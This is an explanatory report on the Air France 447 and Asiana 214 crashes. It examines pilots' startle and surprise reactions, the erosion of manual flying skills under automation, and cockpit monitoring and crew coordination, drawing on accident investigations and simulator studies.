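Startle is a reflex triggered by something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Within about a tenth of a second the eyes blink, the face grimaces, the shoulders rise and the elbows bend. If the threat persists, a stress response follows, in which breathing and heart rate go up and the body releases the hormone cortisol. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, write that startle and the stress after it can narrow attention and disrupt reasoning. These effects outlast the reflex; in experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' performance on a tracking task for at least 30 seconds.

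Surprise is a person's reaction to something that does not fit their expectations and that they cannot immediately explain. It interrupts what they were doing and turns their attention to the cause. It lasts until they find an explanation, which may take a second or several minutes. Rivera, Talone and colleagues, in *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck*, note that people have often used "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably, but each reaction can occur alone. A pilot flying near a thunderstorm may half expect lightning and still be startled by it. A reading that slowly drifts from the correct value can surprise a pilot without startling them.

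Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, proposed a model of how the two reactions affect pilots. In the model, a frame is a person's working understanding of a situation, based on past experience. A pilot with a suitable frame knows where to look, what should happen next and what to do about it, mostly without effort. When an observation contradicts the frame, the pilot is surprised and has to adjust or replace it through deliberate reasoning. Stress makes this harder because it draws attention to whatever is most conspicuous and takes up working memory. A pilot who cannot find a better frame may stay confused or settle on another wrong one.

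According to *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, attention can also narrow onto confirming the mistaken frame, and ambiguous cues make that frame harder to replace. In the model, the confusion comes mainly from the mismatch, and stress makes it worse, so even a calm pilot can do the wrong thing for some time.

### Why the pilot flying kept pulling up

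The BEA thought the disconnection would have surprised any crew, because events in cruise usually develop slowly and pilots concentrate less. But Air France 447's pilot flying was already uneasy. He had been worrying about the turbulence, there was a smell of ozone that he apparently did not recognise, and ice crystals were audibly hitting the aircraft. The BEA suggested that the alarm seemed to confirm his vague fears about the storm belt.

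Turbulence had lowered the nose by about 2 degrees just before the disconnection, which may be why the pilot flying pulled back. The BEA attributed the size of the pull to startle and "emotional shock", made worse by his lack of practice at high altitude and by the unfamiliar control law. The pull came too late to be the startle reflex itself, because neither pilot moved a sidestick for about two seconds after the disconnection, and a reflex would have been over by then. The startle the BEA describes was probably a mix of surprise and the stress that followed the reflex.

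Startle does not explain why the pilot flying Air France 447 kept pulling back on the stick, so the investigators looked for other reasons. They ruled out a badly adjusted seat. During the flight control check before take-off in Rio, he had moved the stick sideways without also pulling it back, but that is weak evidence of what his hand did while he was trying to control the roll in turbulence.

He may have been carrying out his earlier plan. He had wanted to climb for more than half an hour, and the aircraft was at the edge of the cloud layer, with clear sky nearby. The BEA suggested that under stress he may have started the climb "more or less consciously". This explanation fits the first 20 seconds or so, but it fits less well after that, because when his colleague told him to go down, he agreed and pushed the stick forward, though not far enough.

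Another possible explanation is that the pilot feared flying too fast. In cruise, the red strip marking the maximum speed sits only about 10 knots above the current speed on the A330's display, while the mark for the lowest selectable speed is 30 knots below and barely visible. Pilots learn in theory classes about stalls at both high and low speed, but nobody demonstrates flight beyond the maximum speed, and many wrongly take shaking as a sign of excessive speed. On Air France 447 there was also loud aerodynamic noise, and an arrow on the speed display indicated acceleration.

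His actions partly support this. He reduced thrust just before the long stall warning and again during the stall, when he said he had the impression that they had speed. But when the warning started he set maximum thrust, which would be dangerous in an overspeed. The BEA concluded that he was responding to two opposite problems at once. It also offered a simpler explanation, that he set maximum thrust to undo his earlier reduction because he thought it had set off the warning.

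He may also have held the common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which is true only in normal law. The BEA studied other crews who heard a stall warning after losing their airspeed readings, and almost all of them found it surprising and irrelevant. The flight director's commands to climb may have reassured him that he was doing the right thing.

All of these explanations assume that he misunderstood the situation. The BEA also lists the possibility that he wasn't aiming for any particular pitch, because the roll, the speeds and the messages had taken up all his attention. Turbulence may also have masked the aircraft's response to his inputs. This explanation seems the most natural one for the first 20 seconds, when he was visibly struggling with the roll. The best evidence that he feared overspeed comes later, when most of the climb was over. He never told his colleague what he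 was trying to do, and the BEA could not determine it.

### A slow surprise at San Francisco

Asiana 214 had no comparable alarm. The speed fell gradually, and the low-speed alert came very late. The only earlier event that might have startled a pilot was a bright light that no one but the pilot flying reported.

The NTSB did not include startle in its probable cause or contributing factors. It attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy is close to what Landman and colleagues mean by a frame. The pilot flying expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed, so he had little reason to check that it did.

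Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that surprise can occur without startle when an event develops slowly and does not seem immediately threatening. The instructor's account fits this. He recalled wondering about the autothrottle at a point about 11 seconds before he pushed the thrust levers. If his memory is correct, he noticed the mismatch but took a long time to work out what it meant. Startle may have delayed him slightly after the alert, but by then the aircraft was already very low.

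### Surprising pilots in a simulator

In 2013 Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published an experiment in which eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies in a 747 simulator. All eighteen responded correctly when the emergencies occurred as they do in training. When the same emergencies occurred in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

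The three emergencies were a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots also reacted more slowly when they were surprised. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* notes that the experiment took no physiological measurements, so startle may have caused some of the difference. Landman and colleagues add that Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

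Their own experiment was designed to fill that gap. Twenty airline pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from eight stalls and other upsets in a moving simulator. Each then flew the same stall twice, once knowing that it was coming and once believing that the stall exercises were over and a new session on disorientation had begun. The researchers caused the stall by adding a strong tailwind, which cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and secretly trimming the nose up. In the unexpected case, just as the stall started, an experimenter asked for a rating on a sickness scale mounted beside the throttles, so the pilot was looking away from the displays.

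The researchers scored each recovery against steps based on the FAA's stall procedure.

| Step | Pilots who met it when expecting the stall (of 20) | Pilots who met it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autothrottle first | 11 | 6 |
| Push the nose down before any strong roll or rudder input | 16 | 6 |
| Push down promptly and far enough, without a second stall warning | 10 | 5 |
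| Use nose-down trim | 9 | 3 |

The largest decline was in pushing the nose down first. One wing tended to drop during the stall, and most of the surprised pilots rolled hard to level it before they pushed or at about the same time. Air France 447's pilot flying had also concentrated on the roll. But the surprised pilots in the simulator did push the nose down, and all recovered without exceeding any critical limit. On average, they lost about 190 feet more than when they expected the stall. These pilots had practised stalls minutes earlier, and surprise alone did not bring them close to an accident like Air France 447. A simulator also cannot reproduce the stress of a real emergency, and quite a few pilots missed steps even when they expected the stall.

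Surprise also doubled the average time to the first control input, from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although the distraction probably accounts for some of this. Asiana 214's instructor took about as long to react to the low-speed alert as the surprised pilots took to make their first input. The situations are too different for a proper comparison, but a crew that was expecting trouble might have reacted a second or two sooner.

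Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios alone in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. The scenarios included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a blank main display and shifting cargo. The pilots also listened to spoken digits and clicked a button once for an odd number or twice for an even one, so the researchers could measure how fast they processed information while flying.

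After each scenario, the pilots rated from 1 to 5 how startling and how surprising the event had been. They responded 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle. Surprise had no separate effect, and neither reaction clearly affected their accuracy.

Startle slowed the pilots only slightly, by about a fifth of a second from one end of the scale to the other. Having to fly the aircraft slowed them more. Lightning was the most startling event, but the pilots responded to the digits about as quickly after it as during a normal take-off. The engine failure, which they had to correct by hand, slowed them most and for longest. More experienced pilots slowed down less.

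These results do not necessarily contradict the stall experiment, because a pilot can classify digits quickly and still misunderstand what the aircraft is doing. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their events were too simple to require much reframing. Laboratory studies from 2025 are also inconclusive. According to Chen and colleagues, Duchevet and others also found an effect of startle but not of surprise, while Schwartz and others found that startle did not impair performance on a controlled task and improved it slightly when the mental load was high.

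### An explanation or a label?

The BEA inferred from the large, abrupt stick movements on Air France 447's flight recorder that the pilot flying was startled, and then used startle to explain those movements. This would be circular without other evidence, but an alarm had just sounded and the pilot had been anxious beforehand, which gives the inference some support. Such a reaction still cannot explain the crash by itself, because the BEA considered surprise at that moment normal for any crew, and the thirteen other crews it examined had kept control after the same failure.

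It can still be part of the explanation, along with things specific to this flight, such as the pilot's worry about the storm and the flight director's return. The experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled when pilots were surprised and compared the results. They also show how hard it would be to diagnose surprise after an accident. In the stall experiment, pilots' heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute whether or not they expected the stall, though they sweated more when surprised, as measured by the skin's electrical conductance.

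The BEA used the terms "startle" and "surprise" loosely. It attributed the pilot flying's large first roll input to surprise and his large pitch input to startle, although he made both with the same stick at almost the same moment. The choice of word affects what training should try to do. Pilots need a way to calm down if startle is the main problem, but they need practice in working out what is happening if the main problem is surprise. A pilot who has only learned to relax may be calm and still misunderstand the situation.

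### What the BEA recommended

More broadly, the BEA criticized the expectation behind emergency procedures that pilots will first control the flight path and then identify the problem, so that they know which procedure to use. A crew that briefly loses all understanding of the situation may do neither, and then cannot find the right procedure. The BEA thought training left pilots unprepared for this because it repeated exercises they already knew.

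The BEA made three recommendations to EASA on surprise. In FRAN-2012-042, it asked the agency to review training requirements so that crews could keep working together effectively when surprised. In FRAN-2012-043, it asked EASA to ensure that airlines strengthened crew resource management training, which covers teamwork and decision-making, so that pilots acquired suitable automatic responses to unusual and emotionally charged situations. In FRAN-2012-046, it asked EASA to ensure that training scenarios included the effects of surprise.

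Asking for automatic responses is risky, because a response that needs no thought is useful only if it suits almost any situation. In the stall experiment, the surprised pilots automatically levelled the wings, which interfered with the recovery. On Air France 447, leaving the pitch alone would have been a better first response than the one the pilot flying made.

By 2015 both EASA and the FAA were recommending that training for stalls and other upsets include startle and surprise. European rules then added the subject to crew resource management training. The rules came before good evidence on how to teach it. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), an EASA-funded study by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, reported that knowledge of how to train pilots to manage these reactions was limited.

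### Training for something unexpected

Surprising pilots in training is difficult because anyone who enters a simulator expects something to go wrong. Pilots also tell each other about the scenarios, and examiners need standard tests to compare results. Landman and colleagues had to invent a session that never took place, a deception that would probably work only once on each pilot, so an airline could not use it on the same pilots every year.

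Varied training may be a more practical substitute. The researchers who ran the stall experiment trained ten pilots with changing circumstances and exercise orders, and the instructor told them little beforehand. Ten others practised the same skills in a fixed, predictable format. When both groups later faced a new situation, the pilots with varied training were more likely to apply what they had practised, and more of them landed successfully. Casner similarly advises varying emergency drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise.

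NLR and the airline KLM tested a different approach, a short routine that a pilot can use in any unexpected situation. Its steps are to relax, observe and confirm. Forty KLM pilots tried it in Boeing 737 and 747 simulators in 2016. NLR reported that those who applied it were better at some key behaviours, such as collecting information after an unexpected event, and that classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone. The pilots rated the training highly, but NLR concluded that they would need more repetition for it to remain effective. The results are encouraging but not independent, because NLR and KLM had developed the technique and the assessors used KLM's own scoring system. The participants were also volunteers.

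The researchers who ran the stall experiment tested such a routine by teaching twelve pilots a four-step checklist: relax, call out the basic flight readings, describe the problem and make a plan. Twelve others got the same training without the checklist. In four surprising scenarios, the pilots with the checklist planned ahead better and made decisions earlier, but their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they tended to start the checklist too soon. On Air France 447, where the climb built up within seconds, a pause to relax would have helped only if the pilot flying had also stopped pulling back on the sidestick.

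Pilots at an airline learned a simpler routine, turning their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to face their colleague, but it was less successful than the checklist. Very few of them used it in the simulator scenario that followed, and most had a low opinion of it. This may be partly because they had received less explanation and practice than the pilots who learned the checklist.

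KLM has since refined the relax, observe and confirm technique and adopted the training across all its fleets. Halldale's *First Look* presents the first evaluation of the method in everyday airline operations. NLR now offers the training to other airlines. Its promotional page, *Protect your pilots against startle and surprise*, states that NLR's research has underpinned EASA's training requirement since 2018, although NLR's own report cited existing European rules as a reason for doing the research.

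## Manual flying skill

A pilot who recovers from the surprise of taking over from the automation still has to fly the aircraft. Both investigations found that the pilots had little practice at the kind of flying they suddenly had to do.

To fly by hand, a pilot has to scan the instruments and move the controls accurately. The pilot also has to work out where the aircraft should be, whether it has too much or too little energy, and what is wrong when the instruments disagree. Experiments suggest that these thinking skills fade faster than the handling skills. The Asiana 214 pilots failed mostly at the thinking, while the Air France 447 pilots failed at both.

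### What the Air France pilots had practised

All three pilots of Air France 447 had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in an A330 simulator within the previous 15 months. In the exercise, the airspeed readings became unreliable during the climb shortly after take-off. According to the BEA, the aircraft stayed in normal law and no alarm sounded. The pilots practised the pitch and thrust settings for take-off, when the pitch is far too steep for cruise.

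Air France and Airbus made this choice because no airline can rehearse the failure in every phase of flight, and they considered it most dangerous near the ground, when the aircraft's configuration is changing. But between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews reported nine cases in cruise on A330s and A340s, all between 31,000 and 38,000 feet. Seven of the reports mentioned a stall warning. The briefing booklet for the exercise listed the stall warning among the cues that could help a crew, but the pilots never heard it during the exercise.

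Their stall training was older. The table gives the exercises in the BEA's records.

| Pilot | Unreliable airspeed (A330 simulator) | Stall exercises after basic training |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | March 2008 | Stall from level flight at 33,000 feet (A300, 1990); stall and low-speed exercises (A320, 1997 and 2001) |
| Pilot monitoring | December 2008 | Buffet in alternate law (A320, 1998) |
| Pilot flying | February 2009 | Buffet in alternate law, and approach to stall (A320, 2004) |

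The A330 and A340 courses covered only the differences from the A320, and recurrent training did not include stalls. The pilot monitoring had therefore done his last recorded stall exercise more than ten years earlier, and the pilot flying about five years earlier. Both had expected the warning and prepared their response, and both had trained at around 10,000 feet, where the speed drops noticeably before the warning sounds. In cruise, the margin between normal speed and the speed that triggers the warning is so small that a pilot who has learned to associate a stall with an obvious loss of speed may not anticipate one.

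The captain was the only one with any recorded high-altitude handling exercises, from 1990 and 1997, and he was resting when the autopilot disconnected.

The pilot flying presumably knew what a stall was, as he had held a glider licence since 2001 and glider pilots routinely practise stalls. But he lacked experience of an unexpected stall in an airliner at cruising altitude. He had little chance to gain it at work, because above 29,000 feet airspace rules normally require an automatic system to hold the altitude in level cruise. The BEA wrote that training did not make up for this lack of manual flying at high altitude.

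The investigators also thought that a better understanding of how an aircraft trades speed for height could have helped the pilots foresee how quickly their situation would get worse, and begin a descent in time. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, and the subject was part of the theory course for an airline licence. The BEA took the climb as a likely sign that the crew had not absorbed this material. That inference is reasonable, but it holds only if the pilot flying had noticed that he was climbing and more or less meant to, which nobody has established.

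The pilot flying Air France 447 also handled the aircraft poorly. A pilot who had hand-flown an A330 at 35,000 feet even a few times would probably have known how little movement the stick needs there.

### What Asiana's pilots avoided

Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB's board slides. By then, according to Roger Cox of the NTSB in Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*, the aircraft was already at the right speed with its flaps and landing gear out. The pilot only had to raise the nose slightly before touchdown, and the autothrottle closed the thrust levers.

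The policy allowed some manual flying, but one of the airline's contract simulator instructors told the NTSB that flying manually was a "big scare for everybody", because the aircraft would record any mistake and the pilot would be criticized. Retired American captains who had joined Asiana said their first officers would turn down a short cut to the runway if it meant flying the approach by hand. Cox is arguing a case, and these witnesses were describing their colleagues rather than themselves, but the chief pilot confirmed the 1,000-foot habit at the NTSB's public hearing.

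Practice at visual approaches was just as limited. In the simulator, trainees flew a standard circuit around the airport with computed guidance and kept the autopilot and autothrottle on until about three miles from the runway. This was quite different from a long straight-in descent at a speed set by the controller. Lacagnina reports that Asiana did not require trainees to fly a visual approach on passenger flights under an instructor.

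The pilot flying was worried about the visual approach from the planning stage. In an interview summary quoted by KQED, he said it was "very difficult to perform a visual approach with a heavy airplane, always". The other pilots told investigators that he had seemed nervous during the descent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*. Such an experienced captain's worry about landing visually on a clear day is perhaps the strongest evidence against the airline's policy.

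The NTSB concluded that if the pilot flying Asiana 214 had done more manual flying in training, he would most likely have used pitch trim better, noticed the falling speed and added power.

The point about trim is the most convincing. In a 777 trimmed for its approach speed, a pilot can feel the extra pull needed as the aircraft slows. The Asiana 214 pilot did not trim after disconnecting the autopilot. Rosenkrans reports that, according to NTSB investigator William Bramble, the pilot was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at approach speed, so a rise to 22 or 23 was much harder to notice than a rise from zero to 5 or 10 would have been. Bramble thought the failure to trim might have been a habit from the Airbus A320, which the pilot had not trimmed manually. Air France 447's pilots lost the same cue because their A330 trimmed itself.

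It is less clear that more hand-flying would have made him look at the airspeed. He believed the autothrottle was controlling it, and a pilot with excellent manual skills could believe the same. The instructor beside him was a former Korean air force pilot with far more experience of the 777. By Bramble's account, the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, while the pilot flying took at least 24.

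Bramble put more weight on the thinking that flying requires. On an approach with a glideslope, the pilot doesn't have to judge the descent, so the ability to judge it can fade. The pilot flying on Asiana 214 had misjudged the descent well before he began flying by hand. The NTSB named his inadequate training in planning and flying visual approaches as a contributing factor.

### Handling against thinking in a 747 simulator

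Bramble's view has some experimental support. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether years of supervising automation had a similar effect. They tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging 17,844 flying hours, in a full simulator. Eleven said that in normal service they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot and followed the flight director by hand. Only two ever switched off both the autopilot and the flight director, which pilots call flying on raw data.

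The pilots flew an arrival three ways: with full automation, by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and by hand on raw data. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with full automation and in 5 of 48 in each hand-flown condition. They missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 4 of 48 cases with full automation, 11 with the flight director and autothrottle, and 7 on raw data. These differences were not statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' handling was rusty but mostly intact.

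The figure for speed with the autothrottle on is especially relevant because Asiana 214 was flying that way. The researchers suspected a problem with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off.

The pilots did much worse when they had to think for themselves. The researchers took away the navigation computer and left them with radio beacons and paper charts. Nearly all of them could still work the equipment, but seven of the sixteen were off by two miles or more in judging where to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum height, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one made no errors of this kind. The pilots tended to stop checking the chart, so they lost track of where they were and what came next.

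The researchers then made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the messages that would normally announce it.

| Pilots who (of 16) | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | All airspeeds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left their altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

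The airspeed failure is the closest experimental parallel to Air France 447. Every pilot noticed it and all but one identified it, but by then fifteen had followed the false readings until they triggered the stick shaker, which shakes the control column when a stall is near. Half the pilots triggered it at least four times, and one of them thirteen times. Only five added thrust at the first warning, but fourteen lowered the nose, which Air France 447's pilot flying did not do.

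The test was harsher than most real failures because no correct airspeed was available anywhere in the cockpit and the second pilot, who was working for the researchers, offered no help. The result is still sobering because half of these very experienced pilots kept returning to the edge of a stall.

Every couple of minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered most set off the stick shaker most often, with a correlation of 0.76. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the ability to do it themselves. This explanation fits the out-of-the-loop problem well, but the experiment can't establish it. It tested only sixteen pilots, nobody had measured their skills years earlier, and an easily distracted pilot might be bad at diagnosing faults for other reasons.

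### Whether handling fades too

Other researchers are more concerned about manual handling. Casner and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Ebbatson, Harris and others that related pilots' manual performance to how much flying they had done recently, and also found that the skill had weakened somewhat.

The strongest evidence comes from airlines that run both short-haul and long-haul fleets. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), captains and first officers from each kind of fleet hand-flew an instrument landing system approach. Fleet type best predicted their accuracy, and long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice mattered more than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot* compared how pilots in the same four groups moved the stick, using 126 randomly chosen pilots from a European airline who flew a raw-data approach.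 *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) had earlier found a significant effect of practice and training among 57 Airbus pilots.

Casner's team describes handling as largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann describe it as eroding. Much of this disagreement comes from what they measured. Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in service, such as a needle at the end of its scale, so a pilot could get noticeably sloppier without making an error that they would count. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the average distance from the ideal path, which captures much smaller lapses. With only sixteen pilots, Casner's experiment could also easily have missed a real effect. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared more pilots, but these pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets, and long-haul pilots may differ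 from short-haul pilots in other ways.

Newer studies have not settled the question. Reviewers in 2025 still cited Casner's experiment as the modern confirmation of the 1970s research.

The pilot flying Air France 447 had made more landings in the previous six months than his more experienced colleague, so he was in better practice if recent practice counts for more than total hours. But skill at following a landing beam is little evidence of skill at handling an aircraft at 35,000 feet. Short-haul pilots land far more often than long-haul pilots but get no more practice at handling an aircraft at that altitude.

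### Rules and guidance since the accidents

In its interim report of July 2011, the BEA asked EASA to require regular exercises in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. The United States had its own reason to act after Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, less than four months before Air France 447. The captain had pulled back on the control column when the stick shaker warned of a stall, and 50 people died.

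Trainers had for years rewarded pilots for powering out of a stall with as little loss of height as possible, which works badly in thin air with little thrust to spare. FAA guidance of 2012 told them to make lowering the angle of attack the first step, and to stop grading pilots on how much height they lost. In November 2013 the FAA adopted a rule that gave US airlines until March 2019 to introduce several exercises, all of them hand-flown:

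- slow flight
- loss of reliable airspeed
- an instrument departure and arrival
- recovery from upsets (unintended extreme attitudes or speeds)
- recovery from a full stall, going beyond the first warning
- recovery from a bounced landing

The unreliable-airspeed exercise closely matches what happened on Air France 447, and the slow-flight training covers some of what the pilot flying Asiana 214 missed. In its slides, the NTSB cited the new training as a sign that the FAA had accepted the need for more manual flight.

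European airlines have had to train pilots to prevent and recover from upsets since 2016. Since December 2019, new commercial pilots in Europe have also had to fly at least three hours of this training in a real aeroplane before their first course on an airliner that needs two pilots. A small aeroplane handles very differently from an A330, but it can frighten a pilot in a way that a simulator cannot. Simulators are also only as accurate as the flight data behind them, and test pilots rarely take airliners deep into a stall. Because pilots may learn the wrong recovery from an inaccurate simulator, US regulators required better aerodynamic models for the full-stall exercise.

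In January 2013, the FAA warned in Safety Alert for Operators 13002 that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. For everyday flying, it encouraged airlines to let pilots hand-fly when the workload was low and the aircraft was below the altitudes where the rules call for automatic altitude control. EASA published similar advice a few months later. Such alerts are not binding, and Asiana was outside the FAA's system for supervising US airlines.

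In September 2013 a working group of FAA and industry experts published a report on how crews use automation to manage the flight path. Drawing on accidents, incident reports and observations of normal flights, the group found weaknesses in pilots' energy management, stall recovery and handling just after taking over from automation. Together, these weaknesses describe both accidents rather well. The group recommended standards for maintaining manual skills and the knowledge behind them. Its evidence shows that poor handling often accompanies serious trouble, but not how much extra practice would have helped, because the group did not compare these crews with well-practised crews in the same situations.

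In July 2014, the NTSB asked Asiana in recommendation A-14-55 to provide for more manual flight in training and on passenger flights. The airline was already adding simulator hours for landings without automation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). It later added straight-in visual approaches to its syllabus.

Guidance has since moved away from telling pilots how much automation to use. In November 2022 the FAA advised airlines to write policies on managing the flight path, treating hand-flying and automation as alternative ways to do it. Cox welcomes this in Aviation Week and calls the automatic system "just a tool". ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, still warns airlines against relying on automation at the expense of manual skills.

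There is little direct evidence that any of this has made pilots better at taking over. Accidents like these are too rare for their number to show an improvement. In January 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA would have difficulty determining how often airline pilots flew by hand. Seven pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airline, but they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspected that such training repeats a few familiar faults.

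### The risks of practising with passengers aboard

Hand-flying on passenger flights is the cheapest way to get more practice, but it has drawbacks. The pilots in Casner's experiment missed more altitudes and speeds by hand than with the autopilot on, though the difference could have been due to chance. Flying by hand also takes up attention. Bramble cited decades of research in which people checked automated systems less as their manual work increased. This is one of his explanations for what happened on Asiana 214, where the pilot was flying by hand when the speed fell.

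Automation also has a good record. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that Boeing answered the NTSB's criticism by saying the 777's autoflight system had flown more than 200 million hours across several models. That figure doesn't compare automation with hand-flying, and pilots were on board throughout to step in. Still, it suggests that more hand-flying would add a small risk to many ordinary flights to reduce a larger risk on very few.

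However, hand-flying seems to keep pilots' attention on the flight while they are doing it. In Casner's experiment, pilots' thoughts strayed from the flight 20% of the time with full automation, 12% when they followed the flight director by hand, and 7% when they flew by hand on raw data.

Pilots learn the least from the safest form of practice. A pilot who switches off the autopilot on a quiet, clear day and follows the flight director still relies on a computer to work out where to point the aircraft. Casner and colleagues thought this probably wasn't enough even to keep instrument scanning sharp, and it gives no practice in judging a descent. Switching off the flight director as well would exercise both skills, but it makes the job harder for the pilot monitoring, who has to catch the errors.

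The simulator is the only realistic option for practising manual flying at cruising altitude. Thinking skills may need less equipment. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that pilots can maintain their navigation and fault-finding skills on an ordinary computer-based simulator, where mistakes have no consequences and an airline can let pilots make many of them.

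## Monitoring and crew coordination

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. On both flights, the pilot monitoring knew the aircraft much better than the pilot flying. While there was still time to recover, Air France 447's pilot monitoring noticed the climb and, by his own later account, Asiana 214's instructor saw the low speed, but neither corrected the problem in time.

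### Who was leading on Air France 447

The captain left the pilot flying as his deputy without saying so outright, while the more experienced co-pilot took the captain's seat. According to the BEA, this co-pilot had held a management post at the airline's operations centre since May 2008, which kept his flying hours low. Before this trip he had last landed an A330 on 9 March, and he had flown the outbound leg to Rio himself to keep his qualification current.

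The pilot not flying soon took the lead informally. He proposed the detour to the left, and after the autopilot disconnected, he named the failures and gave instructions. The BEA found that the two co-pilots had never explicitly divided the tasks between them.

That left him with an awkward choice if his colleague flew badly. He could give advice or take control from the man the captain had apparently left in charge. Nothing on the recording shows that this held him back, but for the first minute and a half he gave only advice. The BEA later asked for additional criteria for pilots who stand in for a captain.

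### Separate sidesticks and linked columns

An A330 pilot steers with a small sidestick on the outer side of the seat. The two sticks have no mechanical link, so when one pilot pulls, the other pilot's stick stays still. The BEA noted that neither pilot can easily see the other's inputs, and that flying at night in cloud makes it harder to monitor the aircraft's attitude.

The pilot monitoring therefore had to infer from the instruments that the other pilot was pulling back. They showed the nose rising and the altitude increasing, but he took about 20 seconds to mention the climb, seven of them spent reading out messages. The BEA listed his late identification of the deviation among the events that led to the accident.

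If Air France 447's sidesticks had been linked, the monitoring pilot's stick would have moved back within two or three seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. Asiana 214 gives some idea of how much this would have helped, because a 777's two control columns move together. The instructor's column came back as the pilot flying pulled, and the thrust levers between them were at idle, but he did not act on the speed until seven seconds before impact. The comparison slightly understates the value of linked controls, because pilots expect to pull back somewhat near the end of an approach, whereas a stick moving three-quarters of the way back in cruise would have been hard to ignore.

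### Vague instructions and an unannounced change of control

The pilot monitoring on Air France 447 told the pilot flying to watch his speed, to stabilise and, several times, to go back down, but never gave him a target pitch. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose to about 6 degrees nose-up, which he may have thought was enough. The aircraft had been cruising at about 2.5 degrees nose-up, and if either man had said that number aloud, it would have been obvious that 6 degrees was too much.

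He then started calling the captain, one second before the long stall warning began. He called several times, and the captain took about 50 seconds to arrive. Calling the most experienced pilot on board was natural, but it took up attention just when the aircraft was stalling. About ten seconds into the warning, he advised the pilot flying to move the stick sideways as little as possible, which was good advice for controlling the roll but did not address the pitch.

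At 02:11:37 the pilot not flying said "controls to the left" and took priority, which on an A330 means pressing a button that disables the other stick. The pilot flying took priority back almost at once without saying so. Standard practice is for the pilot taking control to announce it, as the pilot flying had done when the autopilot disconnected. Without an announcement, each man could believe he was flying.

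When neither pilot has priority, the A330 adds the two stick inputs together, so a full push and a full pull cancel out. This happened for part of the last minute of Air France 447, when the left-seat pilot was pushing forward and the right-seat pilot was pulling fully back. It probably made little difference by then, because the angle of attack was already about 30 degrees when the left-seat pilot first tried to take control.

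### The Asiana instructor's double role

The instructor on Asiana 214 was in command and monitoring the flight while also teaching. These roles can conflict, because an instructor may let a trainee make and correct a mistake that the pilot monitoring should point out immediately.

The training of Asiana 214's instructor pilot had not prepared him well for his first flight as an instructor. The NTSB's slides describe his simulator training as very structured. He had never supervised a trainee on a passenger flight while an experienced instructor watched him. The NTSB thought such practice would have made him more aware of how unpredictable the job is. It also thought the pilot flying had needed more active coaching.

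According to Rosenkrans, NTSB investigator William Bramble said that the training situation blurred the two roles. The instructor initiated more actions than a pilot monitoring normally would, and the pilot flying was more deferential than normal. The cockpit transcript quoted by Albright has examples. When the pilot flying selected a mode that holds a descent rate, the instructor called out the change. Later the instructor said "one thousand" as the selected descent rate was returned too early to 1,000 feet a minute. He seems to have either suggested or approved the change, so nobody was left to question it.

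The pilot flying then selected flight level change without calling it out, while the instructor was probably attending to the flaps. The NTSB attributed the missing callout to the crew's inconsistent use of Asiana's procedures. A callout would have given the instructor a chance to notice that the selected altitude was above the aircraft.

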